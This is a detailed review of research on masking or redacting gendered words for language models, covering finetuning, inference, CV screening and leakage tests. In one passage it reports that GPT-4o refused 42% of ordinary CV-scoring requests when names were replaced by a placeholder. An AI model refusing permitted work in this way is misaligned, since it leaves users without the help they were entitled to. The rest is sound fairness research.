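The averages are less reliable than they look. For BERT on SST-2, the whole improvement comes from one test, on names and mathematics, where the score fell from 1.15 to 0.31. The average of the other five tests rose from 0.11 to 0.15. Random masking, which doesn't target gender, halved BERT's score on QNLI and nearly doubled it on CoLA. The paper reports no range of scores across repeated runs, so some of the differences may be noise.

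#### Why it might work

The word-prediction loss rewards the model for restoring the original word, so it is not obvious why the method should reduce bias. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues examined 300 altered texts. The model had inserted a neutral word in 46% of them, the original word in 29%, a word of the other gender in 17%, a different word of the same gender in 7%, and the unknown-word token in 1%, so the classifier could still detect the original gender in more than a third of the texts.

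They attribute this to the joint loss, which stays high for many of these texts and forces further training. The classifier misclassified 60% of the texts with the original word restored and 75% of those with a different word of the same gender. However, they trained every model for three passes through the data, so each model trained on every text three times regardless of its loss.

A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned not to rely on gender because it was trained on many texts in which the gender was changed or removed but the label stayed the same. The poor scores with classification loss alone suggest that the replacements also need to be sensible words, which the word-prediction loss encourages.

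### Leaving gendered words out of the loss

So far, masking has meant hiding a word from the model's input. A researcher can also leave the word visible and omit it from the training loss, which is called loss masking. The model can then read "she" but does not learn to predict it.

The distinction matters most for GPT-type models, because each token in their training text is both an input and a prediction target. In "The nurse said that she teaches ballet", predicting "she" from the preceding words teaches the model to associate nurses with women, and predicting "ballet" teaches it to associate women with ballet. If the researcher drops "she" from the loss, the model no longer learns to predict "she" from "nurse", but it still learns to predict "ballet" from "she".

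*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a token's two roles, as a prediction target and as context for later tokens. The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text with wrong but plausible ones, which made the trained models worse at predicting normal text. Dropping exactly those tokens from the loss repaired none of the damage, while marking them as unreliable in the input repaired about 40%. Gendered words are not errors, so the figures may not carry over, but the result confirms that a token masked from the loss still affects the model as context.

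*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares the two kinds of masking in models meant to know little about medicine. Loss masking drops medical tokens from the loss but leaves them in the input. This keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the medical words. Replacement also swaps those tokens in the input for a special token, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

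Researchers sometimes want a model to understand words without learning to produce them. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a one-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts, but excluded the toxic passages from the loss. The model's internal representations became better for recognising toxic text, but the model did not generate more of it.

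They also tried a stronger version that penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability. This made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. The same penalty on "he" and "she" could make a model less likely to use either word, even where the text states someone's gender.

None of these experiments concerns gender, and there seems to be no published study of loss masking for gendered words. Loss masking would probably weaken a model's tendency to write "she" after "nurse" while leaving it able to understand "she" in a prompt. But it only stops the finetuning data from adding to that tendency, so the associations from the model's original training would remain.

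The effect of masking would also depend on which gendered words the list covers. *Surprise Masking* (2026), on masking private data in training text, found that hiding more of the private tokens generally improved privacy, while hiding more of the other tokens generally made the model less useful. Two methods that hid the same share of private tokens could still differ in risk if one left every occurrence of a particular value exposed. Similarly, a list that covers nearly all gendered words but omits "wife" would let the model learn from every "wife" in the data.

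Loss masking does not help with an occupation classifier, because the classifier's loss depends only on the predicted job and gendered words are never among its targets. The only way to keep the classifier from learning from gendered words is to hide them in the input.

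## Masking gendered words at inference

At inference, the model handles one text at a time, so a single unmasked gendered word can determine its answer. McMilin therefore calls complete masking "critical" at this stage. An unmasked word matters less during finetuning, where it is one clue among thousands and only weakens what the model learns.

Complete masking is trivial when a program builds the sentences from a template with no other gendered words, such as "In 1953, [MASK] was a teenager". Real documents are harder. Suppose a researcher applies McMilin's word list to this invented sentence:

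> [MASK] joined the bank in 1953 and retired as its first chairwoman.

The list has no entry for "chairwoman", so the word stays unmasked and the model will almost certainly predict "she". A few such sentences can distort an average. If a model gives "she" a probability of 30% in properly masked sentences and 100% in sentences with an unmasked female word, and one sentence in ten has such a word, the average rises to 37%. That seven-point increase is larger than the effect of date in unmodified BERT on this task.

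### The masked gender task on unmodified models

BERT's original training taught it to fill in masks, so the masked gender task needs no finetuning. McMilin ran it on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa in these steps:

1. Take two templates, one with the date or country at the start of the sentence and one with it at the end.
2. Fill them with "was", "is" or "will be" and one of six life stages, from "a child" to "all grown up". This gives 36 sentences for each date or country.
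3. Repeat for years between 1801 and 2011, and for 20 countries ordered by gender equality, from Afghanistan to Iceland.
4. For each sentence, take the model's five most probable tokens for the mask. Add up the probabilities of the female words among them, then do the same for the male words.
5. Average the totals and correlate them with the order of the dates or countries, as for the finetuned models.

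The life stages stop at adulthood because in many places old people are not evenly split between women and men, so a model could legitimately predict one pronoun more often. The number five is just the default setting of the Hugging Face function that McMilin used.

The table also has results for the subreddit sentences.

| Sentences vary | Model | Correlation, female words | Change per step, female words (points) | Correlation, male words | Change per step, male words (points) |
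|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | BERT-large | 0.826 | 0.235 | −0.116 | −0.016 |
| Date | RoBERTa-large | 0.759 | 0.149 | −0.290 | −0.055 |
| Country | BERT-large | 0.476 | 0.381 | −0.701 | −0.589 |
| Country | RoBERTa-large | 0.724 | 0.277 | −0.525 | −0.247 |
| Subreddit | BERT-large | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.016 |
| Subreddit | RoBERTa-large | 0.335 | 0.071 | −0.300 | −0.074 |

Female words became more probable as the date moved towards the present, but male words hardly became less probable. This is possible because an unmodified model can also predict words such as "it", so the female and male probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Both models gave more probability to gendered pronouns of either kind for dates after 2000, which kept the male probability up. Across countries, by contrast, the probability of male words in BERT-large fell more steadily than the probability of female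 words rose.

The correlations make the effect look larger than it is, because each point is an average of 36 sentences, which removes most of the variation between sentences. The number of test sentences implies about 20 dates, so BERT-large's rise of 0.235 points per step totals only about five percentage points from the first date to the last.

McMilin also calculated the correlations using each item's position in its list rather than the year itself. This makes no difference for evenly spaced years, but it does for countries. Norway and Finland are one step apart in the list, and so are Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, which have the whole middle of the ranking between them. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same list.

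The subreddit results are a rough check on the explanation that these associations come from who gets into the training data. RoBERTa, which was trained partly on web pages that Reddit users had shared, showed an association between subreddit and gender, while BERT, which was not trained on those pages, showed almost none. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

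### Prompts in place of the mask token

In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin extended the task to 14 models and used three prompts to test the GPT-type ones. One prompt, written like the examples companies use to teach models to follow instructions, told the model to read a passage carefully and fill in the pronoun. The other two were unfinished statements for the model to complete with the pronoun. These two had nearly the same words in a different order, to test whether the order mattered.

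BERT-type and GPT-type models generally showed similar associations between gender and date, and between gender and country, though not with every prompt. BERT received the sentences without a prompt, so prompts alone cannot explain the result. Model size had little effect, even though the largest model of known size was more than a thousand times as large as the smallest. Changes companies made after the original training had more effect, especially finetuning on example answers and on people's ratings of answers.

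McMilin points out an odd practical consequence, which is that adding an irrelevant date to a prompt can make a particular pronoun more likely.

### Detecting an underspecified question by changing the date

If a date changes the answer only when the text leaves gender open, then changing the date can reveal whether the text leaves gender open. McMilin turned this into a test with three steps:

1. Put an early date in front of the sentence ("In 1901, …") and read the probability of a female pronoun, as a share of all the pronouns counted.
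2. Do the same with a late date, such as 2016.
3. If the two probabilities differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, classify the sentence as underspecified.

The sentences came from Winogender, a benchmark in which each sentence mentions a person by occupation and a second person, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. McMilin's doctor sentences belong to this set. The 480 sentences combined 60 occupations, four ways of describing the second person and two kinds of sentence. In three quarters of them the pronoun's gender was open, so a test that always answered "underspecified" would be right 75% of the time. McMilin therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the test's accuracy on underspecified sentences and its accuracy on well-specified ones. A test that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

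A simplified version dropped the second person and stated the gender directly in some sentences, as in "The female engineer said that [MASK] would need more time".

| Model | Underspecified sentences detected | Well-specified sentences recognised | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 89% | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3 | 69% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
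| GPT-3.5, finetuned on example answers | 74% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, finetuned on human ratings | 71% | 74% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 100% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 47% | 93% | 70% | 86% |

The test works well for some models, but its results are erratic. RoBERTa-large did well on the original sentences but little better than chance on the simplified ones, which ought to be easier. GPT-4 recognised every well-specified sentence but missed three quarters of the underspecified ones, because changing the date barely affected its predictions. McMilin suspects that newer models had seen Winogender during training, which could have weakened the effect of the date.

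The test also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model's prediction may stay the same, which are that the text states the gender or that the model has a stereotype too strong for a date to shift. In the sentence about the doctor who tells a man about a vacation, the date moved the prediction of the GPT-3.5 version finetuned on human ratings by 0.0 points. The test therefore classified the sentence as well specified, although the sentence doesn't state the doctor's gender.

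The test is now mostly of historical interest. McMilin last ran it in February 2024, and there seems to be no published repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. It also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, so nobody can run it on a model whose provider returns only text. More recent, related studies examine what models do when nothing in the text states a gender.

### Texts with no gendered words

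McMilin's sentences contain almost nothing but a date. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, wanted more varied sentences in which no word leans towards either gender. They scored each word w by how often it appears near "she" and near "he" in the Pile, a public collection of training text:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A score of 0 here means a word is tied equally closely to "he" and "she". Belem and colleagues picked 500 words with scores near 0 and had ChatGPT write short sentences that used each word with one of the two pronouns. They made a version of each sentence with the other pronoun, then removed unnatural pairs and pairs with a strongly gendered word.

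They called a model neutral on a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. On the shortest sentences, about five words long, the 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and stricter limits on the words hardly changed the scores. For "We appreciate that [pronoun]'s here", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". In AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), the same team warns that if a model writes the male version much more often, its output could suggest that men's company is worth more.

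Part of the result may be simpler than that. A score of 0 does not mean that a word occurs equally often near "he" and "she", because PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is. Written out with counts, the score is:

δ(w) = log(count of w near "she" ÷ count of w near "he") − log(count of "she" ÷ count of "he")

If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a word with a score of 0 occurs twice as often near "he" as near "she". A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would make the male sentence about twice as probable as the female one and exceed the 1.65 limit, even though it had learned no stereotype about the words.

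This can't be the whole explanation, because some models leaned the other way. On the shortest sentences, MPT-30B favored the female version more often than the male one by 58 percentage points, while Mixtral favored the male version by 52 points. On the occupational sentences that remained from Winogender and a similar benchmark after the same filtering, every model favored the male version by more than 40 points. Researchers who mask gendered words should not assume that a model's default is male, or that it is the same for every kind of text.

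#### Words that describe somebody else

Chen and colleagues tested whether a stereotyped word affects a model's guess about a person's gender even when the word does not describe that person. They collected 124 stereotyped places, activities and other concepts and put each into two kinds of sentence. In direct sentences, the person does something with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In indirect sentences, the person only comes across it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". A control sentence left the concept out. They then asked nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of LLaMA 3.1, for the person's likely gender.

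Answers shifted towards the stereotype even when the person only walked past the store instead of shopping there. In these indirect sentences, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift was 73% as large as in the direct sentences.

The next-word probabilities show the same pattern. In the four models without instruction training, the direct sentences multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 (a log-odds increase of 0.81), and the indirect ones multiplied them by about 1.9 (an increase of 0.66).

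The separate figures for each gender are less certain. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the log-odds slightly towards women in the indirect sentences, so the control is not a perfect match. Asking a model for a likely gender also prompts a guess that it might not make in an ordinary task.

The finding still matters for masking because it suggests that words about other people can affect what a model infers about the subject. Suppose a researcher uses coreference resolution to mask only the words that refer to Mrs Adeyemi. Her biography might still mention her sister's nail salon, which could lead the model to associate Mrs Adeyemi with women. Masking "sister" would not prevent this, because "nail salon" would remain.

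Models don't always assign a gender when a text doesn't state one. *ProText* gives examples in which GPT and Gemini models rewrote such texts using words like "individual", "client" or "they". One Gemini model described someone who was buying a present for "my husband" as "the customer". These examples were selected, so they show that models can leave gender open, but not how often they do.

### When finetuning and inference do not match

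If a researcher has finetuned the model, the effect of masking at inference also depends on whether they masked the finetuning text. In an invented example, a simple classifier chooses between "nurse" and "doctor" by adding up a score for each word it knows, and picks "nurse" if the total is positive. In a biography of a woman who teaches ballet, only "she" and "ballet" have scores.

Suppose finetuning on unmasked biographies gives "she" a score of 1.0 and "ballet" a score of 0.2. Finetuning on masked biographies gives "she" no score, because the word never appears. "Ballet" gets 0.6, because the classifier relies more on other words that are common in women's biographies. The probability of "nurse" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)), where total is the sum of the scores of the words in the biography.

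| Finetuned on | Run on | Total score | Probability of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked text | Unmasked text | 1.2 | 77% |
| Unmasked text | Masked text | 0.2 | 55% |
| Masked text | Masked text | 0.6 | 65% |
| Masked text | Unmasked text | 0.6 | 65% |

Masking only at inference reduces the influence of gender the most in this example. The classifier could rely on "she" during finetuning, so it learned little from "ballet". At inference it has neither a pronoun nor a strong substitute. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, because finetuning fitted its scores to texts that contain a pronoun.

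Both mismatched cases are less predictable with BERT. A BERT classifier finetuned on masked text retains what it learned about "she" in its original training, and the finetuning hasn't trained it to use or ignore the word. If the classifier then runs on unmasked text, "she" may push the prediction towards "nurse". The figure in the bottom row of the table would then be above 65%, but only testing would show by how much.

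In the reverse case, a BERT classifier is finetuned on ordinary text and then run on text with mask tokens, which were absent from its finetuning data. The remedy that Hase and colleagues tested should also work here. The finetuning data would include a masked and an unmasked copy of each biography, both labeled with the same occupation. The classifier can still learn from "she" in the unmasked copies, so its input should always be masked at inference.

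A developer can easily create smaller mismatches by accident, for example by adding titles to the word list after finetuning or switching from mask tokens to deletion. The simplest protection is to store the list and the masking program with the model and use the same versions for finetuning and inference.

McMilin's models were finetuned on long texts, often with several masks, but then had to fill one mask in a sentence of about six words. This change of format may explain some of the difference between them and the unmodified models.

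### Redacting documents before sending them to a chat model

Most people who use a chat model can't finetune it, but they can remove gendered words from a document before they send it. Employers have good reason to do this with CVs. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymised CVs and added cues to gender and ethnic background, including names, titles, pronouns and gender-coded descriptions, without changing the qualifications. In all ten combinations of model and assigned role, the male versions received higher salary estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

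Other tests have found a preference for women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 CVs in Japanese format, each under 12 women's names and 12 men's names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same CV scored 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name. These conflicting results are an argument for redacting gender cues, which, unlike correcting for bias, doesn't require knowing which gender a model favours.

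Hoffstedde and colleagues then compared two remedies. An instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference. Replacing each name with a placeholder almost eliminated the effect, which fell from 0.139 points by 0.135 in the four models they could compare.

The second result was bound to happen because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Redaction made them identical, so any remaining difference in the results was noise. The experiment is good evidence that the instruction failed, but it can't show how well redaction works on real CVs, which differ in many other ways. The name-detection program found every name, but this was easy because every candidate had the surname Sato.

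The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests with redacted names. Hoffstedde and colleagues believe this happened because the placeholder, which labelled the name as a private person's, conflicted with the model's safety filter. An ordinary phrase such as "the applicant" might avoid the problem, but they did not test one.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) examined the gender cues that remain after redaction. They wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, voluntary work and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. One version might mention building custom PCs and another baking pastries. When 18 models scored the CVs one at a time, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight on average. When the models compared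 each CV with a version that had no such details, the male versions did better in only two of the four groups.

Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped hobbies, so the results show how models can react to such cues, not how much discrimination real applicants face. Some of the details, such as membership of a robotics club, may also be relevant to a job. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the disparities, and on average made them slightly larger.

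Hobbies are easier to find and remove than cues in the choice of ordinary words. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) removed the names and neutralised the gendered nouns in German CVs written by language models, and found that gender was still detectable.

For someone who wants to redact CVs before sending them to a chat model, these studies suggest the following precautions:

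- Remove the name everywhere it occurs, including in email addresses and profile links. Japanese CVs usually include a photograph, which also has to go if the model receives the whole file.
- Replace gendered words with ordinary neutral ones, and try the result on a small sample to see whether the model refuses any requests.
- Leave out hobbies and voluntary work unless they matter for the job.
- Do not rely on an instruction to ignore gender as a substitute for redaction.
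- Check the reply as well as the input. A model that has received no gendered words may still call the applicant "he", and anyone who reads its summary will then see a gender that the model guessed.

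## Measuring how much gender signal remains

Reading a sample of masked documents shows how many gendered words the program missed, but not how much the other words reveal about gender. To measure that, researchers train a classifier to guess each person's gender from the masked text. If it does better than chance, the text still carries a gender signal, which researchers call leakage, and a model built for another purpose could pick it up.

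### The leakage test

The standard test has five steps:

1. Mask all the texts with the list and program meant for real use.
2. Split them into training, validation and test sets. Keep all texts about one person in the same set, so that the classifier can't score well by recognising people.
3. Train a new classifier to predict gender from the masked training texts. A classifier trained on unmasked text would have learned to look for "she" and might miss subtler cues.
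4. Run it on the test texts.
5. Compare its score with what someone could get without reading the texts.

When a dataset has more men than women, the accuracy to beat is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always answering "man". For the recommendation letters, this is 69% rather than 50%.

Three other measures are less sensitive to the share of men:

- Balanced accuracy, which McMilin used to test for underspecified sentences, here averages the classifier's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, so guessing scores 50%.
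- Macro F1 is the average of an F1 score for women and one for men. For women, precision is the share of "woman" answers that are right, recall is the share of women the classifier finds, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Guessing has no single macro F1 score, because the score depends on how often one guesses "woman".
- The AUC, which Moricz used for Swedish tweets, depends only on how well the classifier ranks women against men, so guessing scores 0.5.

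The simplest solution is to balance the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues took 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time and knowing a person's occupation wouldn't improve the odds. After scrubbing, a classifier that only counted words reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%.

### A classifier can fail while the signal is still there

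A high classifier score proves that the text still reveals gender. Some signal may remain even when the score is low, because a different classifier or more training might find it.

The clearest example comes from hospital notes. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed 20 gendered words from about 1,300 notes, then trained BERT and Clinical BERT, a version with further training on clinical text, to predict the patient's gender. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

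| Model | Original notes, one pass through the data | Masked notes, one pass | Masked notes, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

With 20 words removed, BERT recovered most of its original score after ten passes, though after one pass the removal appeared to have hidden gender completely.

The measured gender signal also depends on the type of classifier. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), a word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.75 on masked CVs, while BigBird, a BERT-type model for long documents, reached 0.82. Similarly, in *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023), some methods for removing gender from a model's internal representations hid it from a linear classifier, but a small neural network could still recover it.

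Even two classifiers of the same design can give different estimates of how much gender signal remains. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained one network to process tweets and a second to predict the author's gender from the first network's internal representation. They also trained the first network to make the second fail, and the second network's accuracy fell to about 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 58.5%.

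The lowest score in the CV study may understate how much gender signal remained. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted up to 40,000 of the features that BigBird relied on most, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.54. But they had trained the classifier before the deletions, and one trained on the reduced CVs might have used other cues.

A score far below chance also shows that gender signal remains. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) swapped the sex cues in short patient descriptions, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband", and asked GPT-4o-mini for each patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.18, meaning it ranked a man and a woman the wrong way round 82% of the time, so reversing its answers would give an AUC of 0.82. When they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. Replacing the same cues with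 a redaction mark hid more, since the resulting AUC of 0.74 is closer to 0.5 than 0.18 is.

A leakage test gives only a minimum for the gender signal that remains. It is worth trying at least one word-counting classifier and one large language model, and training each until its validation score stops improving.

### The recommendation letters

Alexander and colleagues applied the test to their 8,992 letters, 2,787 about women and 6,205 about men. With only the names hidden, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identified the applicant's gender 99.9% of the time. They then masked the explicitly gendered words and trained DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2 on the masked letters.

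Their abstract reports accuracy of "up to 68%" and concludes that prediction remains better than chance. However, the highest accuracy in the results for this version of the letters is 63.3%, which is below the 69% majority baseline. Whether it beats chance depends on what counts as chance:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "man" | 69% | 0.41 | 50% |
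| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.48 | 50% |
| Answer "man" at random 69% of the time | 57% | 0.50 | 50% |
| DistilBERT | 63% | 0.58 | 57% |

The share of men determines the first three rows. DistilBERT beats all three guessing methods on macro F1 and balanced accuracy, and on accuracy it loses only to "always man". This is expected, because Alexander and colleagues chose the training settings by macro F1, which penalises a classifier for ignoring women.

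DistilBERT classified 40% of the women and 26% of the men as women. With about 900 letters in the test set, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. So the claim that some gender signal remains holds, but the signal is weak, and "up to 68%" describes it poorly.

#### Removing further cues

They next looked for implicit cues using TF-IDF and SHAP. TF-IDF scores identify words more distinctive of one group's letters than the other's, and SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to a trained classifier's prediction. With each method they picked ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives for each gender, masked them, and retrained the classifiers.

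| Model | Words masked | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Explicit only | 63.3% | 0.577 | 57.3% |
| DistilBERT | Explicit and SHAP words | 59.7% | 0.550 | 56.0% |
| DistilBERT | Explicit and TF-IDF words | 61.0% | 0.563 | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | Explicit only | 61.0% | 0.553 | 55.0% |
| RoBERTa | Explicit and SHAP words | 58.5% | 0.550 | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | Explicit and TF-IDF words | 55.5% | 0.530 | 54.0% |
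| Llama 2 | Explicit only | 61.2% | 0.561 | 56.3% |
| Llama 2 | Explicit and SHAP words | 69.0% | 0.408 | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | Explicit and TF-IDF words | 68.5% | 0.407 | 49.7% |

The abstract also reports drops of up to 5.5% in accuracy and 2.7% in macro F1, both meaning percentage points. The accuracy drop came from RoBERTa with the TF-IDF words masked, and the macro F1 drop came from DistilBERT with the SHAP words masked. Balanced accuracy hardly changed in either model, and RoBERTa's rose slightly when the SHAP words were masked. Masking up to 60 extra words therefore removed little of the gender signal.

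After this extra masking, Llama 2's accuracies are the only ones in the table near 68%, which is the accuracy of always answering "man". The unknown-word token may have caused this, so Llama 2's drop of about 15 points in macro F1 is weak evidence about the gender signal in the letters.

The two methods also disagree about individual words. "Leadership" is slightly more distinctive of women's letters by TF-IDF. Yet masking it changed DistilBERT's prediction from "man" to "woman" about nine times and from "woman" to "man" only three times, which suggests that the word had pushed the model toward "man". Lists of "male" and "female" words from such methods are best treated as hypotheses to check.

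Masking single words may have achieved so little because much of the remaining gender signal lies in what the letters discuss. In a further experiment, Alexander and colleagues sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and gave a new classifier only the list of topics in each letter. Its balanced accuracy was 56%, almost the same as DistilBERT's with the full text.

### Biographies and obituaries

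Saran and George, at the University at Buffalo, found much stronger signals. They used 728,321 short Wikipedia biographies known as WikiBios, 99,994 longer Wikipedia biographies, and 26,661 New York Times obituaries. They masked the texts in three cumulative steps:

1. Replace titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx".
2. Replace gendered pronouns with forms of "they".
3. Replace names with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "child" for "son".

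They trained a word-counting classifier and BERT to predict gender, and asked LLaMA-2 to do so without any training on the task. The last column below, calculated from their figures, compares the classifier with a baseline that always answers "man". It gives the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier avoids, so 0% is no better than the baseline and 100% is perfect.

| Texts | Share of men | Classifier | Accuracy, step 1 | Accuracy, step 3 | Baseline errors avoided, step 3 |
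|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios | 83% | Word counts | 91.1% | 86.5% | 21% |
| WikiBios | 83% | BERT | 92.3% | 88.2% | 31% |
| WikiBios | 83% | LLaMA-2 | 95.2% | 82.8% | −1% |
| Longer biographies | 70% | Word counts | 94.7% | 92.7% | 76% |
| Longer biographies | 70% | BERT | 93.2% | 87.7% | 59% |
| Obituaries | 82% | Word counts | 93.5% | 89.2% | 40% |
| Obituaries | 82% | BERT | 96.5% | 96.4% | 80% |
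| Obituaries | 82% | LLaMA-2 | 97.9% | 86.5% | 25% |

BERT's result on the obituaries is the strongest evidence of leakage here. It was wrong on fewer than 4 obituaries in 100, although it could process only the first 512 tokens of each. Always answering "man" would be wrong on about 18 in 100.

LLaMA-2's 82.8% accuracy on WikiBios shows little about how much gender signal remains. Always answering "man" would score 83%, but LLaMA-2 had no training data from which to learn that most subjects were men, so its similar score doesn't show that the signal is gone. It might have answered "man" almost every time, or it might have classified 83% of the men and 83% of the women correctly, which would be a strong signal. Macro F1 or AUC would distinguish these cases, but Saran and George report only accuracy.

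The description of step 1 is inconsistent. One passage says it changes only titles, another says it also removes pronouns, and a third calls LLaMA-2's step 1 input "unmodified text". The pronouns were probably already gone at step 1. The gender labels came from counting pronouns, so a classifier that could see them should have been almost perfect, but the word-counting classifier was wrong on 9% of WikiBios. If the pronouns were gone, the drop from step 1 to step 3 shows only the added effect of masking names and nouns.

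Some of the word-counting classifier's reported coefficients also conflict. Positive coefficients point towards men and negative ones towards women. "Wife" is +37.6 in the text, which makes sense because most people with a wife in these biographies are men. It is −11.8 in a table, but that row may be meant for "husband", which has that value in the text. "Performer" has two values at the same step, −6.5 and +1.2, although this kind of classifier has one coefficient per word. The coefficients are therefore only a rough guide, but they matter less than the accuracies.

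### CVs and clinical notes

Differences in people's jobs could explain much of the leakage in biographies. Parasurama and Sedoc controlled for this using CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They paired men's CVs with women's that had the same type of degree and field of study, and similar experience and skills. This left 174,000 pairs from 709,000 CVs.

| Removed from the paired CVs | Classifier | AUC |
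|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| The same, plus gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same, plus hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same, plus hobbies | BigBird | 0.82 |

Removing names reduced the gender signal most, and removing hobbies barely changed it. The hobbies in these real CVs seem to have revealed little about gender that other words didn't already, unlike the stereotyped hobbies that Tan and colleagues added to CVs. BigBird's AUC was still 0.80 among people who had applied for the same job.

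The German CVs that Leininger and colleagues studied allow even tighter control. They had language models write CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 20 men's and 20 women's names. The underlying qualifications were therefore identical, and guessing would score 50%. After they removed the names and neutralised the gendered nouns, a word-counting classifier still identified the gender of the original name:

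| Model that wrote the CVs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 |

The classifier needed only about five words on average for the GPT-4o-mini CVs. These models evidently used different words depending on the name in the prompt. People may not do this as consistently in their own CVs, so the accuracies may not apply to human writing.

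In medicine, Minot and colleagues also built a word list from a large set of intensive-care records. They ranked words by how differently notes about women and men used them, then deleted words from the top of the ranking. Deleting the first 268 words cut the Matthews correlation from above 0.9 to about 0.2. It reached zero only after they deleted the words behind nearly 80% of the measured difference, which shortened many notes drastically. A list built this way catches cues that people wouldn't think to list, but it is specific to one collection of texts and may need rebuilding for another.

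### What the remaining cues are

Part of the leakage comes from gendered words that the masking lists missed. The words that best predicted gender in De-Arteaga and colleagues' scrubbed biographies were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which is on their eleven-word list. In Parasurama and Sedoc's masked CVs, BigBird relied on words including "his", "actress", "mom" and "brother". A longer list would remove these words, so both studies overstate how much signal survives thorough masking.

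Other cues are harder to remove. The examples below come from these two studies, from Saran and George and from Minot and colleagues.

| Type of cue | Examples | What makes it hard to mask |
|---|---|---|
| Missed names | "Saldivar" | Name recognisers miss some names, especially non-Western ones |
| Family life | "the couple", "first marriage", "married" | The words are neutral, but appear more in one gender's texts |
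| Occupation | "footballer", "nurse", "soprano" | It may be what the model has to predict |
| Health | "breast cancer", "heart attack", "hysterectomy" | It may matter for treatment |
| Military service | "army", "navy", "air force" | It is part of the person's history |
| Schools and clubs | "Wellesley", "scout", Greek letters from fraternity and sorority names | There are too many to list |

Occupation was the most common reason in a sample of LLaMA-2's explanations for its guesses on the fully masked texts, at 28%, ahead of names that the masking had missed. Historical or geographical context accounted for 19%, family language for 11% and institutions for 9%.

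The cues also differ by gender. Saran and George masked titles and pronouns in the obituaries, then sorted the words that most influenced BERT. Academic and military words made up 22% of the words pointing to men and 7% of those pointing to women. Family words made up 18% for men and 34% for women, and health words made up 8% and 19%.

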